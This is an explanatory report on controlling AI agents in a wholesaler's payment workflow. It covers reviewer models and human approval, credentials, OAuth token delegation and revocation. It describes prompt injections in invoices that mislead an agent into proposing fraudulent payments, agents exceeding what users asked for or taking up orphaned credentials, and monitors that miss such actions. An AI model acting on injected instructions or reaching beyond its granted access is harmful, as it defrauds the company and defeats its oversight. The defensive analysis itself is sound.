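*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as reviewers of code that agents had submitted as complete. Each request had one correct and one wrong version, as determined by hidden tests. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seven of the models were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were strict but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code.

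Of the wholesaler's 10,000 actions, the lenient reviewers would approve at least 154 of the 200 bad ones. The strict reviewers would block at least 4,000 of the 9,800 good actions, and someone would then have to resolve those cases.

Anthropic reports much better results for its own reviewer, which blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

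Cuadron and Gupta's reviewer checked whether finished work was correct, and whoever produced the wrong versions had believed they were right. Anthropic's reviewer looks for actions that are dangerous or that nobody asked for, such as deleting shared files. When it missed one, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

At the wholesaler, an agent reviewer is therefore more likely to notice a payment unrelated to any order than a quantity misread by the agent under review. Its main advantage is that it can check all 10,000 actions, including the thousands that no person would have time for.

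Checking work against outside facts improves correctness more than getting a second opinion. Cuadron and Gupta also had agents work through series of 20 dependent programming requests. Telling the agents only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the work, raised the share of series they completed from 51% to 59%. In a separate experiment with two models, naming the failed test once helped about as much as rejecting the work three times without details. The wholesaler could similarly use a program that compares the invoice with the order and reports which line differs.

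A company can also catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, of which exactly one was true. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, and two models that accept the same pair share a mistake. The wholesaler could ask its reviewers whether an invoice matches the order and, separately, whether the invoice differs from the order. This catches only reviewers that contradict themselves, so two models that give wrong but consistent answers would still pass.

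### What a 93% approval rate shows

Since agents are imperfect reviewers, many companies ask a person to approve each action. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identity for AI agents, warns that relying heavily on these approvals creates consent fatigue. It compares the problem to attacks on phone-based login, in which a thief who has someone's password triggers repeated login requests until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often trains people to click in the same way, so their approval no longer shows that anyone took responsibility for the action.

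People often cite one figure as evidence of this. Parkinson and colleagues, for example, cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's article on how it built auto mode, which doesn't state the sample size, the period or what the users were approving. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%.

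Neither rate shows that people were careless. If 200 of 10,000 requests are bad, a perfect approver would approve 98% of all requests, a higher share than the users approved. Distinguishing careful approval from approval without review requires knowing how many requests should have been refused.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

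Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had no code of their own to lose. People guarding their own company's money may well do better. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

In the same experiment, inattentive human approvers added little to an automated reviewer. The automated reviewer missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those, so 110 would have passed both. If their mistakes had been independent, about 100 would have passed. People's mistakes were therefore nearly independent of the model's, as separation of duties requires, but people missed so many dangerous commands that this hardly helped.

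Part of the problem is the number of requests. If the wholesaler's agents send one manager 400 requests a day, spending 30 seconds on each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and 30 seconds is barely enough to open an invoice and the matching order. At two minutes each, the requests would take more than 13 hours.

### Making approvals worth reading

The most direct remedy is to send the manager fewer, more serious requests. If only 20 of the 400 reached her, she could spend five minutes on each and finish in 1 hour and 40 minutes. She would spend half as much time in total and ten times as much on each decision. The other 380 would depend on programs, agent reviewers and spending limits, so the company should decide which requests can skip the manager based on what could go wrong and whether anyone could reverse it.

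If the company doesn't reduce the number of approval requests, its staff probably will. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Parkinson and colleagues point out that narrow standing permissions increase this pressure because the agent has to ask more often. They propose, among other things, that an agent that has used up its allowance of extra permissions should send its owner one combined request.

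Approving a whole plan also reduces the number of decisions. NIST mentions these "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. People do seem to engage with plans. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may exist only because a plan gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting a plan over coding style doesn't improve security. The agent also writes its plan before it reads the documents that may mislead it. If the manager approves a plan to pay this week's 60 matched invoices, the approval should cover only those invoices, accounts and amounts, and any change should require her approval.

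The content of an approval request matters as much as how often the approver receives one. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. An agent might mistakenly summarise a fraudulent payment as "Process the outstanding invoice from our regular supplier". A more useful request would show £4,800 going to an account added yesterday that the company has never paid before. A fixed program should take these details from the accounting system's records, because an agent that has misunderstood the invoice will also describe it wrongly.

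A company can also let an agent screen requests before they reach a person. In Eisenach and colleagues' system, a reviewer model with no tools judges each risky action and may suggest a safer way to do the same thing. The proposing agent can accept the suggestion, withdraw the action, or defend its choice, and a person decides only if the two still disagree. If nobody is available, the system refuses the action.

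This leaves people much less to review, but they see only the cases on which the models disagree, so they never see a mistake that both models make. The risk may be greater when the reviewer is the same model as the proposer, as it is in this system unless someone configures a smaller one. The wholesaler should therefore have a person check a random sample of the actions on which the agents agreed. In the earlier example with 85 shared mistakes, about one agreed action in 116 would be bad, so checking 20 a day would find one about every six working days. That is too slow to protect any single payment but quick enough to reveal a pattern within a few weeks.

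### An arrangement for the wholesaler

The wholesaler can now assign the roles separately for each kind of action.

| Action | Proposer | Approver | Executor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice | Intake agent | Program that matches it with the order | Accounting system | Program that looks for duplicates |
| Pay up to £5,000 to an account the company has paid before | Intake agent | Matching program, then an approval agent | Payment program with a daily limit | Person who checks a random sample |
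| Pay more than £5,000 | Intake agent | The same two checks, then a manager | Payment program | Person who checks every payment against the bank statement |
| Create a supplier or change its bank details | Intake agent | Person who confirms by phone, using a number that did not come from the request | Accounting system | Finance manager who reads a weekly list of changes |
| Sign or renew a contract | Agent or employee | Manager with authority to sign | The same manager | Finance manager |

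In the contract row, one manager both approves and executes the contract. This is acceptable only because someone else proposes it and the finance manager sees it afterwards. For larger contracts, the company would want a second signature.

Every person in the arrangement also needs a named deputy. Refusing payments while the manager is on holiday is safe for a day or two, but by the end of the week suppliers will be calling, and the easiest solution will be for her to lend somebody her login.

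## Deciding which credentials people may give to agents

A manager who lends an agent her login before a holiday is deciding what the agent can access, and so is an administrator who pastes an old key into an agent's settings, though neither would probably describe it that way. A company can make these decisions in advance by setting rules for which credentials an agent may have, who may issue them and when they expire. The rules work only while people follow them, but the company could adopt them this week without buying anything.

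### Four ways to give an agent access

People usually connect an agent in one of four ways. The set-up times below are rough estimates for a small company.

| Arrangement | Set-up | What the log shows | What to revoke | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's login | Minutes | The employee | The password, open sessions and every connection the employee approved | The employee on paper, though the agent acted |
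| A shared service account | Minutes, if the account exists | The account, which several programs use | The account, which stops all of those programs | Often nobody in particular |
| The agent's own long-lived key | About an hour | The agent, or anyone who has copied its key | One key | The agent's owner |
| The agent's own account, with access granted per task | Days | The agent, the task and whoever requested it | The account and any access still open | The agent's owner and whoever approved the task |

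An employee can give an AI tool access to their email without revealing a password, just by clicking "allow" when the tool requests it. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports on data from customers of the security company Nudge Security. The median customer with at least one agent had seven. The agents often ran on the access of whoever set them up, and the connections lasted until someone revoked them. Changing the employee's password may leave these connections working, so the organisation would have to find and cancel each one.

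Although the employee's name is in the log, few organisations hold the employee responsible for the agent's actions. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 6% said that responsibility for an agent's unwanted action falls on the user who started it. Another 28% named the security or IT team, 25% named the developers, and 15% did not know.

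An agent that shares a service account is hard to stop without disrupting the other programs that use it. If the intake agent misbehaves while using the nightly job's account, disabling the account also stops bank statements from reaching the ledger. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys*, a guide for compliance teams, notes that narrowing a shared credential's permissions also restricts every other program that uses it.

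If an agent has its own key, the organisation can cancel that key without stopping anything else. But a static key works for anyone who has it, as NIST points out, so a thief's requests would appear in the log under the agent's name.

In the fourth arrangement, the agent keeps one account for its whole life and gets extra access only when a task needs it. The intake agent could always read orders but could enter invoices only while processing a batch. Workload identities and token exchange can automate much of this, but someone has to set them up. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, lists eight steps, including finding every role that agents share with people, creating a separate role for each agent, and blocking agents from taking on human roles. In Baron's survey, half the respondents said that handling credentials for a typical agent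 takes a day or more, and about a third did not know. Baron suggests that this effort makes shared accounts and long-lived keys tempting.

An agent that only reads a public price list probably needs no more than its own key. The payment agent's credentials justify several days' work. Control Institute adds the option of giving no access yet, which it recommends when a company cannot name an owner for the agent or log what it does.

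### Rules for issuing a credential

Every credential needs a named owner and a written purpose. The owner is the person colleagues call when the agent does something unexpected. Control Institute advises choosing someone from the team that deployed the agent, because the team that built the system it connects to may know nothing about the agent. Reviewers can compare the agent's permissions with the written purpose. If the intake agent's purpose is to enter invoices from the accounts mailbox, it doesn't need permission to change bank details. Someone other than the owner should grant the permissions, so that no one can both request access and approve it.

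Reading and writing need separate credentials. An agent that looks for duplicate invoices with a read-only credential cannot delete one, whether by mistake or because of a hidden instruction. Adding write access later is also harder to overlook, because somebody has to issue a new credential instead of ticking a box. But if both credentials are stored in the same folder, they are no safer than a single credential with both permissions.

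Nobody should put a secret in a prompt or a configuration file. A model can repeat whatever it reads, and NIST warns that keys often sit unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords after reading whole configuration files. It is safer to keep credentials in a secrets store, a program that supplies them directly to the tool making the request, so the model never sees them. The rule should also cover conversations, because some agents can ask their user for more information partway through a task, and NIST warns that they could use this to ask for a password.

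Access should have an expiry date, so that it ends even if everyone forgets about it. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry becomes permanent in practice. But expiry can also interrupt work. If the payment agent's access lapses on the last Friday of the month, suppliers go unpaid, so the owner and a deputy need a reminder a couple of weeks earlier. Access still needs an expiry date even if its key is regularly replaced. Replacing the key limits how long a stolen copy works, but the new key has all the old permissions, including any the agent no longer needs.

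Access should also end when an agent is retired. An agent that nobody uses can still have working credentials, as Pogorelec reported in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). When an agent's owner leaves, the company should transfer the agent to someone else or shut it down. Closing the owner's login may not cancel keys the owner created. If the agent runs on the owner's login, closing that login stops the agent, and a colleague may then ask IT to keep the account open for a few more weeks. An owner's move to another department is easier to miss because no account closes, and Nudge Security warns that an agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes roles.

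A changed workflow needs new approval, because the approver judged a particular job with particular permissions. Microsoft recommends new approval whenever a workflow changes "materially", which people could interpret differently. The wholesaler could define a material change as a new tool, a new source of documents, added write permission, or a higher spending limit.

### How the rules wear away

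In July 2026, Microsoft described a pattern of permission creep. An agent starts with read-only access, its team later wants it to fix what it finds, and it gets write access through a role broader than the team intended. Microsoft gives no figures on how often this happens, but each step is plausible.

At the wholesaler, an agent might gain a risky combination of permissions over nine months, with three people each approving a sensible request but nobody approving the combination. In January, the agent gets permission to read the ledger and report duplicate invoices. In March, the accounts department lets it delete them. The accounting system has no role just for deleting duplicates, so the administrator assigns "accounts editor", which also allows changes to suppliers' bank details. In September, somebody connects the accounts mailbox so that the agent can ask suppliers about unclear invoices.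 The agent now reads text from outsiders and can change where suppliers' payments go.

A reviewer in September who looked only at the mailbox request would probably have approved it. Microsoft similarly notes that when an agent has access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each connection may look low-risk alone. The reviewer therefore needs to see the agent's full list of permissions and its original purpose, as well as the latest request.

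NIST's account of August 2026 describes a shortcut in which people install an agent on their own computer and run it under their own user account, often to write software or prepare spreadsheets and presentations. The agent can then act as that person and reach everything the account can, without anyone having granted it access. A clerk at the wholesaler who wants help with a spreadsheet may not realise that the laptop is still signed in to the bank.

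Because nobody requests a credential, nobody records its owner, purpose or expiry date. NIST adds that local agents make a central register hard to keep and encourage people to store long-lived keys in local files. Reviewing permission requests would catch the ledger agent whose permissions keep growing, but not the clerk's agent. The company also needs to state which agents staff may install and provide one that is easy to get. NIST says the "secure path" must also be the "easy path" for consumers, and this seems just as true for staff working to a deadline.

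### How many organisations share credentials

Postman makes software for building and testing APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results of Postman's survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives about agents. Three in ten respondents let agents use the same credentials as any other API client. About a third had given every agent its own identity, and only 9% had a process for retiring one. Postman has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells Passport, a product for governing agents' access to APIs (Chehab, *Enterprises*, 2026).

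The companies that seemed best organised were more likely to share credentials. Of those that call themselves API-first, meaning they design the API before the software around it, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of those that are not API-first at all. Postman's researchers caution that this is only a correlation, and that the API-first respondents lean towards executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do.

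API-first companies also run many more agents, which could explain the gap by itself. Suppose, in a made-up example, that each agent at any company has a 5% chance of ending up on a shared credential. A company with five agents would then have a 23% chance of having at least one such agent, and a company with eleven would have a 43% chance. The API-first companies may therefore be no more careless with each agent than the others.

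The Cloud Security Alliance's surveys asked IT and security staff instead. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey that Baron reports and helped to write the questions. In it, 43% said their agents used shared service accounts, 36% said they used dedicated identities, and 31% said they used a person's identity. The answers overlap because many organisations use several arrangements. Only 32% could "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a person's. The report's summary says the other 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" them, which is stronger than the answers support.

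Strata, another identity vendor, paid for a survey of 285 professionals in September and October 2025. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026) reports that 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Strata presents both figures as current use. It also says that 35% rely on shared service accounts, but this figure may include planned use too.

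Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 professionals. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and governing agents, paid for the survey. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. That is more than twice Postman's figure, perhaps because security staff know of procedures that developers do not. Although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, 82% had discovered an unknown one in the past year.

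Figures on harm are harder to interpret. Dashlane's *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (2026) reports that 72% of businesses had an incident related to agents' credentials or access in the past year. Dashlane sells password management, and its survey covered 800 IT and security leaders and 3,000 workers in the US, the UK and France. Token Security's survey found a lower figure, 65%, even though it asked about agent-related incidents of any kind. The surveys used different samples and may have defined incidents differently, so neither figure is a reliable rate.

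The three estimates for shared credentials are closer together, at about 30%, 35% and 43%. All three come from surveys that asked people about their own organisations, and the surveys' sponsors sell a remedy. The estimates are good enough to show that sharing is common, but not whether it is becoming more common.

### Why companies keep rules that people break

Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), based on a survey with the identity-security company Oasis Security, reports that 78% of organisations lack policies for creating AI identities. An organisation can write such policies in an afternoon using a shared spreadsheet, whereas a new identity system needs a budget and usually a project. In Baron's survey, 53% of organisations used human approval for agents' sensitive actions, and 32% used automatic checks while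 the agent ran.

Rules also cover software too old for modern controls. Suppose the wholesaler's stock system is fifteen years old and accepts only a username and password, so it cannot check a token's scope or expiry. An administrator can still create a separate login for the agent, give it the narrowest role available, record an expiry date in a calendar and disable the login by hand that day. If the system allows only one login for all outside programs, Control Institute would treat sharing it as a temporary exception, with an owner, an expiry date, extra monitoring and a deadline for replacing it.

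Technical controls also depend on these decisions. For example, someone has to decide that a system should cut off access after 30 days. Once the wholesaler has made these decisions, it can use software to apply some of them, starting with a request form that issues no credential until the owner, purpose and expiry date are filled in.

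## Giving agents their own identities and limited, delegated authority

After the request form is approved, the agent still needs a working credential. An administrator could create a key and paste it into the agent's settings, but that would create the kind of long-lived secret the rules are meant to prevent. Instead, software can issue credentials while the agent works, each valid for one job and a few minutes. Most of the parts already exist, because companies have needed them for ordinary programs for years.

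*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, works through an example of an agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and proposes payments. The wholesaler's intake agent does nearly the same job, so one of its requests can show how the parts work together.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose Anna, a clerk, asks the intake agent to process invoice 4417, a £4,800 bill for mixing bowls. The agent needs permission to propose this payment, but not to approve or release it.

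The agent first needs a workload identity, a verifiable identity that a platform issues to a running program. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) as one way to provide this, and SPIRE is the software that implements it. When the intake agent starts, SPIRE checks the process from outside, looking at details such as which machine it is on, which account it runs under and which software image it came from. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate and a private key, and replaces them before they expire. The certificate contains a name made up of the company's domain and a path such as "accounts/intake-agent", so the agent can prove what it is without being given a password.

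Next, Anna signs in through the company's usual login page and starts the task. The agent's runtime, the ordinary program that runs the model and calls its tools, receives a token that identifies her as the user. The runtime keeps this token out of the model's context.

The runtime now has proof of who Anna is and proof of what the agent is, but neither lets it propose a payment. It sends both to the company's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, and specifies the service to call and the operation to perform. The server checks both proofs against the company's rules and returns a scoped token that works only at the payment system. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines this exchange as a standard extension of OAuth, the protocol behind the "allow" button that connects an app to someone's email.

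Finally, the runtime sends the proposed payment to the payment system along with the token, and the payment system decides whether to accept it.

### What the token contains

A simplified version of the token looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "anna",
  "act": { "sub": "intake-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "payments:propose",
  "exp": "10:10 on 4 December 2026"
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What could happen without it |
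|---|---|---|
| sub | The user the agent is acting for | The payment system could not apply Anna's own limits |
| act | The agent that is acting | The log would show only Anna, as if the agent had borrowed her login |
| aud | The service that should accept the token | Another service that received the token could reuse it at the payment system |
| scope | The permitted operation | The agent might also approve or release payments |
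| exp | The expiry time | A stolen copy would work indefinitely |

A real token gives its expiry time in seconds since 1970 and identifies the server that issued it. The server signs the whole token, so changing any field makes the signature invalid.

The payment system checks the signature, the receiving service, the expiry and the operation. It should then apply the limits of both parties. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes an agent's own rights from those it exercises for somebody else, and delegated rights must never exceed those of the person who delegated them. Anna may change suppliers' bank details but the agent may not, so the agent can't do so on her behalf. In symbols, the agent should be able to do only what lies in

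P(Anna) ∩ P(agent) ∩ T

where P is the set of permissions each party has and T is the set the task needs.

The two names also give the payment system a record of who started the work, which it needs to keep duties separate. It can list Anna and the agent as proposers and refuse approval from either of them, or from an approval agent acting for Anna.

Jones and colleagues also allow a form of exchange called impersonation, in which the new token identifies Anna but not the agent. The payment system then cannot distinguish the two, as if she had lent the agent her password. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise token exchange and still leave the agent out of the log. The quickest way to check whether a token identifies the agent is to look for the "act" field.

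The wholesaler's agents should each have their own identity, because a shared account would undo the separation of their duties. They should not use one arrangement in the Coalition for Secure AI's guidance, which lets a "crew" of collaborating agents share a service account, with a label for the group.

A workload identity establishes which program is running, but not whether its model has been manipulated. An agent that has just read an invoice containing malicious instructions still passes the same checks. For riskier agents, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a signed list of the approved code and model, which a separate service checks against what is loaded. This protects against an attacker who swaps the model and keeps the agent's credentials. But a company that rents its model over the internet can usually check only its own code, and must trust the provider about the model.

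### What each further protection prevents

The "aud" field only helps if the receiving service checks it. Suppose the intake agent sends a token to a document-reading service that an attacker controls. If the payment system accepts any token with a valid signature, the attacker can forward the token there and act with the agent's authority. Audience restriction prevents this because each service refuses tokens meant for another. A legitimate tool can cause a similar problem through token passthrough, which means passing the agent's token to the next service instead of getting its own. The next service then can't tell whether the agent or the tool is calling.

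Even with audience restriction, a thief who steals a payment token can use it at the payment system, because an ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. NIST recommends protocols that tie a token to its rightful sender, such as DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). With DPoP, the runtime creates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the runtime sends a fresh statement signed with the private key, giving the time and the address it is calling. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot produce that statement, but one who controls the agent's computer can, because the private key is there too.

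The scope "payments:propose" covers every payment, although Anna asked for only one. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token contain structured details of the operation, such as invoice 4417, a maximum of £4,800 and a particular bank account. As with approval requests, the account number should come from the supplier's record, not from the agent. Otherwise a fraudulent invoice could result in a valid, narrowly scoped token that authorises payment to a fraudster.

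One request may pass through several internal services. The payment system might get an exchange rate from a currency service and then call the bank connection, which would normally receive only the payment system's identity. Transaction tokens are designed to carry the original context along the whole route, so the bank connection could also identify the invoice as number 4417 and trace the request back through the intake agent to Anna. NIST describes the tokens' purpose as helping to ensure that authority narrows as it passes from one party to the next.

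Some systems, such as the wholesaler's old stock system, do not accept any of these tokens. Like a secrets store, a credential broker keeps such a system's password away from the model, but it also makes the request itself. The agent sends the broker its request with a short-lived token. The broker checks the token, logs in to the stock system with the password and returns the result. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026) compares 16 identity and authorisation tools for agents, including one from Aembit that keeps other systems' credentials out of the agent this way.

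The broker can also add limits that the old stock system lacks, such as allowing the agent to read stock levels but not change them. However, the stock system's log will show only the broker's login, so the broker has to record which agent made each request. The broker is also an attractive target because it holds so many credentials. Although it protects the password, an agent that has accepted a hidden instruction can still ask it to do anything it permits.

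### Authority that shrinks along a chain

If invoice 4417 is in euros, the intake agent could ask a currency agent to convert the amount. The currency agent does not need permission to propose payments. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that authority narrow each time one agent delegates to another, and that delegated tokens last seconds to minutes.

| Party | Authority for this task | Lasts for |
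|---|---|---|
| Anna | Read any invoice, propose payments, change suppliers | Her working session |
| Intake agent, acting for Anna | Read invoice 4417 and propose its payment | 10 minutes |
| Currency agent, working for the intake agent | Read the amount, currency and date of invoice 4417 | 1 minute |

If A₀ is Anna's authority, A₁ the intake agent's and A₂ the currency agent's, the rule is

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂

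The agents' combined delegated authority then never exceeds Anna's, whatever they say to each other. But agents also have rights of their own. If the currency agent can open any web page and the intake agent can pass it a supplier's price list, together they can disclose the list, which neither could do alone. The company's list of combined powers therefore has to include each agent's own rights as well as what others delegate to it.

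The authorisation server should enforce limits on what an agent can pass on, since a misled agent might ask to pass on all its authority. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the scope and lifetime of delegated tokens but leave the decision to the server, so a company can follow the standard and still issue a helper a token as broad as its parent's. The Coalition for Secure AI also advises setting a maximum number of delegation steps. The wholesaler could allow two, after which the server would refuse further exchanges. The wholesaler can't control how far an outside company's agent passes the work on, but it can limit what access it gives that agent and for how long.

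It is less clear how a service at the end of a chain should use the record of earlier agents. Token exchange allows the "act" field to list these agents, nested inside one another. Under the standard, though, the service may consider only the user and the current agent when deciding whether to allow a request, and the earlier agents are listed only for information. A service that follows this rule cannot refuse a request merely because an agent it distrusts handled the work earlier in the chain.

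Different companies also have no agreed way to keep that record intact. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain of actors across successive exchanges. It proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. A company might want to show its own auditors the whole chain but show a supplier only the last agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a more basic gap. Specifications for several kinds of token have no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom, or to mark whether the actor is a person, an agent or another program.

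The wholesaler can avoid most of this if its own authorisation server issues every token in the chain, because it can then set one format and one set of rules. It also records on each invoice who has handled it, so the payment system does not have to reconstruct that history from a token.

### A stolen key, a stolen token and a misled agent

How much a credential's short lifetime helps depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose the program that releases payments has a daily limit of £20,000, and someone steals its credential.

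A thief who steals a 90-day key at a random moment has 45 days left on average, enough to release up to £900,000 at the daily limit of £20,000 if nobody notices. A thief who steals a 10-minute token has five minutes on average, which is still enough to spend a full day's limit, so a short life alone leaves a substantial loss. If the token covers only invoice 4417 and the bank account on file, the thief can only pay £4,800 to the wholesaler's real supplier.

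Short expiry times help even more when credentials leak through old files, as many do. If a company replaces its key every 90 days, a key in a month-old log has about a two in three chance of still working, whereas a 10-minute token in yesterday's log has already expired.

Short-lived tokens make agents dependent on the authorisation server. An agent needs 48 of them in an eight-hour day, and if the server is down for more than ten minutes, every agent that relies on it stops. That is probably acceptable for supplier payments, which can wait an hour, but the company should decide in advance who may pay an urgent bill by hand.

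Now suppose that nobody steals a credential, but at nine in the morning a hidden instruction in an invoice causes the intake agent to propose payments to a fraudulent supplier. When the agent's token expires at ten past nine, the runtime requests another, and the server issues it because the agent's certificate is genuine and Anna is still signed in. By five o'clock the agent may have used 48 tokens, each valid for no more than ten minutes.

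The other protections do little here either. The agent is calling the right service, so audience restriction does not stop it. Its runtime has the right private key, so it passes the proof-of-possession check. A broker would keep passwords from the agent but would still carry out its requests.

If the authorisation server issues each new token after checking only that the agent is genuine and the user is signed in, a 10-minute token is in effect a permission that lasts all day. The server should also require an open task, take the permitted invoice, account and amount from the accounting system, and close the task once the agent has proposed the payment. The misled agent could then request any number of tokens, but each would allow it to propose only the payment Anna asked for. A hidden instruction could still influence that payment, for instance by getting the agent to overlook a missing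 delivery, which is one reason for further checks on individual actions.

Limiting an agent's authority works only if the agent can't get access another way. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authority may come across orphaned credentials and use them to gain more. A narrowly scoped token gives little protection if an old key from a nightly job is still in a file the agent can read.

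### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

If the finance manager notices the odd payments and switches the agent off, she ends the run but does not revoke the authority the agent has been using. Copies of its tokens may still work, and any helpers it started may still be running. Payments it has already proposed are still in the queue. The server may also restart the agent automatically, as servers often do when a program stops unexpectedly, and SPIRE would give the new process a fresh certificate.

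If an organisation revokes an agent's authority without stopping the agent, the process keeps running, retains everything it has read, and can still use any credential the organisation forgot to revoke.

| Action | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | The current run | Copies of tokens, helper agents, payments in the queue, an automatic restart |
| Block the agent's identity at the authorisation server | The issue of new tokens | Use of existing tokens until they expire |
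| Revoke existing tokens | Access to services that check for revocation | Access to services that check only the signature and expiry |
| Revoke tokens passed to helpers | The helpers' delegated access | Anything the helpers can do with their own rights |

Revoking a token does not always take effect at once, because a service can verify a signed token without contacting the server that issued it. Local verification is fast and works during an outage at the issuer, but it doesn't detect that a token has been revoked. If the service checks every request with the issuer, revocation is almost immediate, but an outage at the issuer blocks all requests. Alternatively, the service can subscribe to notices of revoked tokens, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends.

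If a service does neither, a revoked token keeps working until it expires. An agent that proposes a payment every five seconds could submit 120 more if the token has ten minutes left, or 12 if it has one. For the payment system, checking with the issuer on each request seems worth the risk of an outage. For a service that only reads price lists, waiting for the token to expire is probably fine.

The wholesaler should therefore block new tokens first, so that a restarted agent cannot get any. It can then revoke existing tokens, including those passed to helpers, stop the process, and hold queued payments for a person to review. It can only find out how long these steps take by rehearsing them.

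A company investigating an agent may not need to cut off its access entirely. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions milder responses, such as narrowing the agent's credentials or turning off automatic payments so that a person has to approve each one. Suppliers still get paid during the investigation. Retiring an agent permanently takes more work, since the company also has to erase the agent's private keys, deal with any sensitive data it stored and keep its logs for later audits.

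### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The wholesaler could build Anna's request today from published specifications. IDPro's *Assembly Required* calls the main problem an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. New proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats and other parts already in wide use. The account is by one of the people behind a proposal for agents at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth.

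*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply workload identity and OAuth to agents and defines no new protocols. Its authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. By September, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the original draft's status page. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change or never become a standard.

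| Specification | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange, audience restriction, detailed authorisation requests, proof of possession and token revocation | Published by the IETF |
| SPIFFE | Published open specification, already in use |
| Applying these to AI agents | IETF working group draft |
| Transaction tokens | Still in development when NIST described them in August |
| Common formats for delegation chains | Drafts by individuals, with no formal standing |

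The assembly argument is convincing for a single agent inside one company, but weaker for chains that cross company boundaries, because the gaps that Prasad and McGuinness describe there are in the specifications themselves. Published standards may also be less useful in practice than they look. In comments to NIST on agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the fine-grained results that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have deployed.

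NIST has mostly been gathering views. It took comments on a draft concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, from 5 February to 2 April 2026. In the paper, NIST asked some basic questions, such as how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to handle an agent acting on someone's behalf. NIST limited the proposed project to agents inside organisations and left untrusted outside agents for later.

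The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Many of those interested have a commercial stake in the subject. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) summarises the response from the password company 1Password, which sees agent identity as a set of separate challenges, including identification, attestation, enrolment and authentication. That fits Anna's request, in which each step dealt with a different question.

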